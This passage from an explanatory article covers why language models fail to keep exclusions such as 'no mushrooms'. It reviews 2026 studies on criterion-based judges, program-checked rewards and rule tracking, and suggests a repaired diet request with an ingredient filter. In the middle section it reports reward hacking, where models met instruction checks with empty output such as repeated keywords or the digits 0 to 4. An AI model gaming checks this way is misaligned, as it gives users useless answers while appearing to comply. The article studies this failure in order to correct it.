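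A language model can also do all of the checking. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 requests, and a language model judged each criterion separately. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on these judgements raised its score by 8.4 points on one outside test and 10.1 points on another. The second test uses multi-turn conversations, although every training request had only one turn. This makes it more plausible that such training would help with a second diet plan.

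The judge's criterion needs to define precisely what the exclusion covers. When one criterion told a poem to avoid alliteration, the judge flagged "his heart" until the experts defined the term more narrowly. "No nuts" would also need a careful definition. The weight of each criterion matters too. Mehta and colleagues average the required criteria, so if "no mushrooms" were one of 20, breaking it would remove only a twentieth of that part of the reward. Their method also allows penalties, which could lower the reward further when a response includes a forbidden food.

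### Scoring compliance separately

When a single score covers the whole reply, raters who overlook the risotto still reward the apology. A separate check of the menu would lower the score for including the risotto, however polite the reply was. In the earlier example with inattentive raters, training multiplies the odds of the polite, correct reply over the polite, faulty one by about 1.4. Adding an extra point for every plan without mushrooms would raise that factor to about 32,000.

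Adding the scores together doesn't fully solve the problem. Even with one extra point for leaving out the mushrooms, the curt plan would score slightly lower than the polite plan that includes them. A developer could increase the bonus for compliance or give no credit for tone unless the plan passes the check.

Rewarding compliance alone causes a different problem, because even an empty response satisfies an exclusion. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' models answered a maths question about a flower shop by repeating the keywords it had to include. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same weakness in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model. When a request required exactly five numbers in the answer, it replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4.

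Yoon and colleagues also trained small models with program-checked rewards in five set-ups. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 27% to 45%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the answers' quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

Pyatkin and colleagues added a general preference score. A reply that passed at least one check earned a bonus if a reward model also rated it highly, and a penalty if it didn't. This recovered most of the loss on a test of general chat quality, where the score had fallen from 33.5 to 21.3 and now rose to 31.6. But the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 for the program's reward alone and 25.5 before the training. A plan that left out nuts but included mushrooms could also still earn the bonus, because a reply had to pass only one check.

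Yoon and colleagues kept more of the gain by comparing each reply with two earlier replies that the model wrote before training, one with the constraints and one without. They calculated how probable each reply would be if the model had seen only the basic request. A new reply that met at least one constraint earned a bonus if its probability fell between those of the two earlier replies. It earned nothing if it was more probable than the unconstrained reply, because rewarding very predictable text had led to repetition. With this method, average compliance rose to 35% and quality stayed at 4.6.

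These experiments separate compliance from general quality, but neither team measured politeness. The idea that scoring tone separately would stop an apology from making up for mushrooms the user asked to leave out is still an inference from how the rewards work.

### Tracking the rules and obeying them

If models included mushrooms because they had lost track of the current rules, teaching them to keep an accurate list should solve the problem. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B to do this. In the scripted conversations, the user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules over four to eight turns, and the model listed the current and withdrawn rules before each answer.

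The first stage of training used correct lists and replies that followed them. In the second, the model trained only on its own outputs that had a correct list and a reply that passed every check. Llama then produced a perfect list in 92% of turns when the kinds of rule were familiar, and in 51% when the test included six new kinds.

Llama didn't reliably obey the lists even when they were better. It followed withdrawn rules more often than before, a failure the researchers call relapse. On the test with new kinds of rule, the relapse rate rose from 13.0% to 24.6%.

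In a third stage, Varshney and Yadav trained the model on 931 pairs of its own replies. In about 70% of the pairs, the worse reply followed a withdrawn rule, and in the rest it broke a current one. The relapse rate fell to 9.4%, while the accuracy of the lists hardly changed. When the researchers swapped the labels on half of the pairs, the training had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the comparisons rather than from extra training.

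Relapse is almost the reverse of the mushroom problem, because the model follows a rule that no longer applies. The share of current rules that the replies met is therefore a more relevant measure. It rose from 79.9% before training to 85.3% after the first two stages, then fell to 83.4% after the third. A version of the third stage that used only pairs about current rules raised the share to 88.1%, but relapse also rose, to 28.4%. The model may therefore need training against the specific mistake, even when it can state the rule. The full training also lowered the pass rate on a general instruction-following test from 72.5% to 66.0%.

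### Changing the request

Users can't retrain a commercial chat model, but they can change what it reads and check what it writes.

| Remedy | What it changes | What success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| List allowed foods | Removes the forbidden name and narrows the choice of dishes | Naming the food or the wide choice of dishes contributed |
| Name a category, such as fungi | Removes the word "mushroom" but keeps the ban | The word itself contributed |
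| Start a new conversation | Removes the failed plan, the complaint and the apology | Something in the earlier conversation contributed |
| Ask for a separate check | Lets the model write first and look for faults later | Writing a correct plan in one pass was too hard |
| Filter ingredients by program | Catches forbidden foods before the user sees the plan | Nothing about why the model chose them |

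The evidence for listing allowed foods is indirect. Rana suggests wording that doesn't name the forbidden item, but didn't test it. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed over 99% of coding rules that matched how they usually write code. Compliance was about nine percentage points lower for rules that didn't. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but didn't test whether stating the replacement would help.

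Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, compared positive and negative versions of the same instruction. When they told 11 models to answer "using exactly" a given number of words, 49.5% of the answers had the right length. When they told the models to avoid any other number, only 28.9% did. But "Do not fail to answer using exactly" that number worked as well as the positive version. In a related test with nine models, compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7% when a positive instruction put the number at the end. Negative wording therefore can't explain the whole difference. Word counts are also only a rough guide to how models handle exclusions such as forbidden foods.

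There is less reason to expect that naming a category instead of the item will help. Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a concept was still detectable inside the model when it was described but not named. A category can also exclude more than the user intended. Taken literally, "no fungi" rules out bread made with yeast as well as porcini.

There is more evidence for starting a new conversation. While preparing their training data, Castricato and colleagues found that rewritten replies tended to keep the forbidden topic if the plan for the original conversation was still in the context, so they removed the plan. They give no figures. Their plan also called for the forbidden topic, so it may have influenced the replies more than a rejected menu would. Huang and colleagues' experiment also supports starting again, since carried-over errors disappeared when the context didn't include the model's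 earlier replies.

If the conversation has to continue, restating the current rules may help. In the StateWise tests, a program that added a correct list of them at every turn raised the share that untrained Llama met from 79.9% to 87.7%. Relapse was 38.0% when the list also named withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading and 14.8% when it didn't. In another test, asking untrained Llama to write the list itself lowered the share of rules it met from 79.3% to 58.7%. Varshney and Yadav found that only 0.3% of these lists were correct.

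The earlier evidence that some models do better with a second pass supports using a separate check. In DriftBench, models marked broken constraints as met, which is a reason to keep the check out of the original reply.

In meal planning, filtering has the most direct evidence, because Xie and colleagues' program relied on it and met every hard constraint. Agarwal prepared training data with a simpler filter, a program that searched 900 recipes and replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter. This removes the banned ingredient's name but doesn't guarantee a sensible dish, and a careless version could turn peanut butter into "peanut olive oil".

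### Telling the model to stop apologising

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether telling a model to stop apologising makes it more likely to keep an exclusion. In the nearest evidence, Alnasser and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between apologising and changing a claim. If apologies made corrections less likely, one would expect a negative correlation. But the models were free to apologise or not, so this doesn't show what would happen if a user forbade apologies.

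"Stop apologising" is itself an exclusion, but a model that follows this instruction about wording won't necessarily follow one about food. If the next meal plan still contains mushrooms, the instruction has only removed the apology. If many plans improve, the experiment with four versions of the second reply could help show why.

### A repaired diet request

A user could combine several of these remedies by opening a new conversation and sending this request:

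> Plan breakfast, lunch and dinner for seven days. Use only oats, rice, pasta, potatoes, eggs, chicken, salmon, lentils, chickpeas, yoghurt, cheese, tomatoes, peppers, courgettes, spinach, carrots, onions, apples, berries, olive oil, herbs and spices. Leave out mushrooms and nuts. List every ingredient of every dish, including those in sauces and stock. If you can't fill a meal from this list, write "no suitable meal".

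The list of allowed foods gives the model many ingredients to choose from. The request still names the forbidden foods because the ban in the Taboo experiment helped far more than it hurt. The full ingredient lists make hidden mushrooms easier to find, and the last sentence lets the model report that it can't fill a meal.

The user, or the company behind a diet app, can then run a program that searches the ingredients for words such as "mushroom", "porcini", "shiitake", "almond" and "cashew". Searching for "nut" alone would also flag nutmeg and butternut squash. If the program flags Thursday's vegetable risotto because it contains porcini stock, the user opens another new conversation, repeats the rules and asks for one dinner without mentioning the risotto. The program checks the new dish too, and the other 20 meals stay as they are.

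If this works, a researcher would still have to test the changes one at a time to learn which one made the difference.

The program can only search the ingredients the model has reported, and only for words on its list, so someone with a nut allergy would still need to check the labels of the products they buy.
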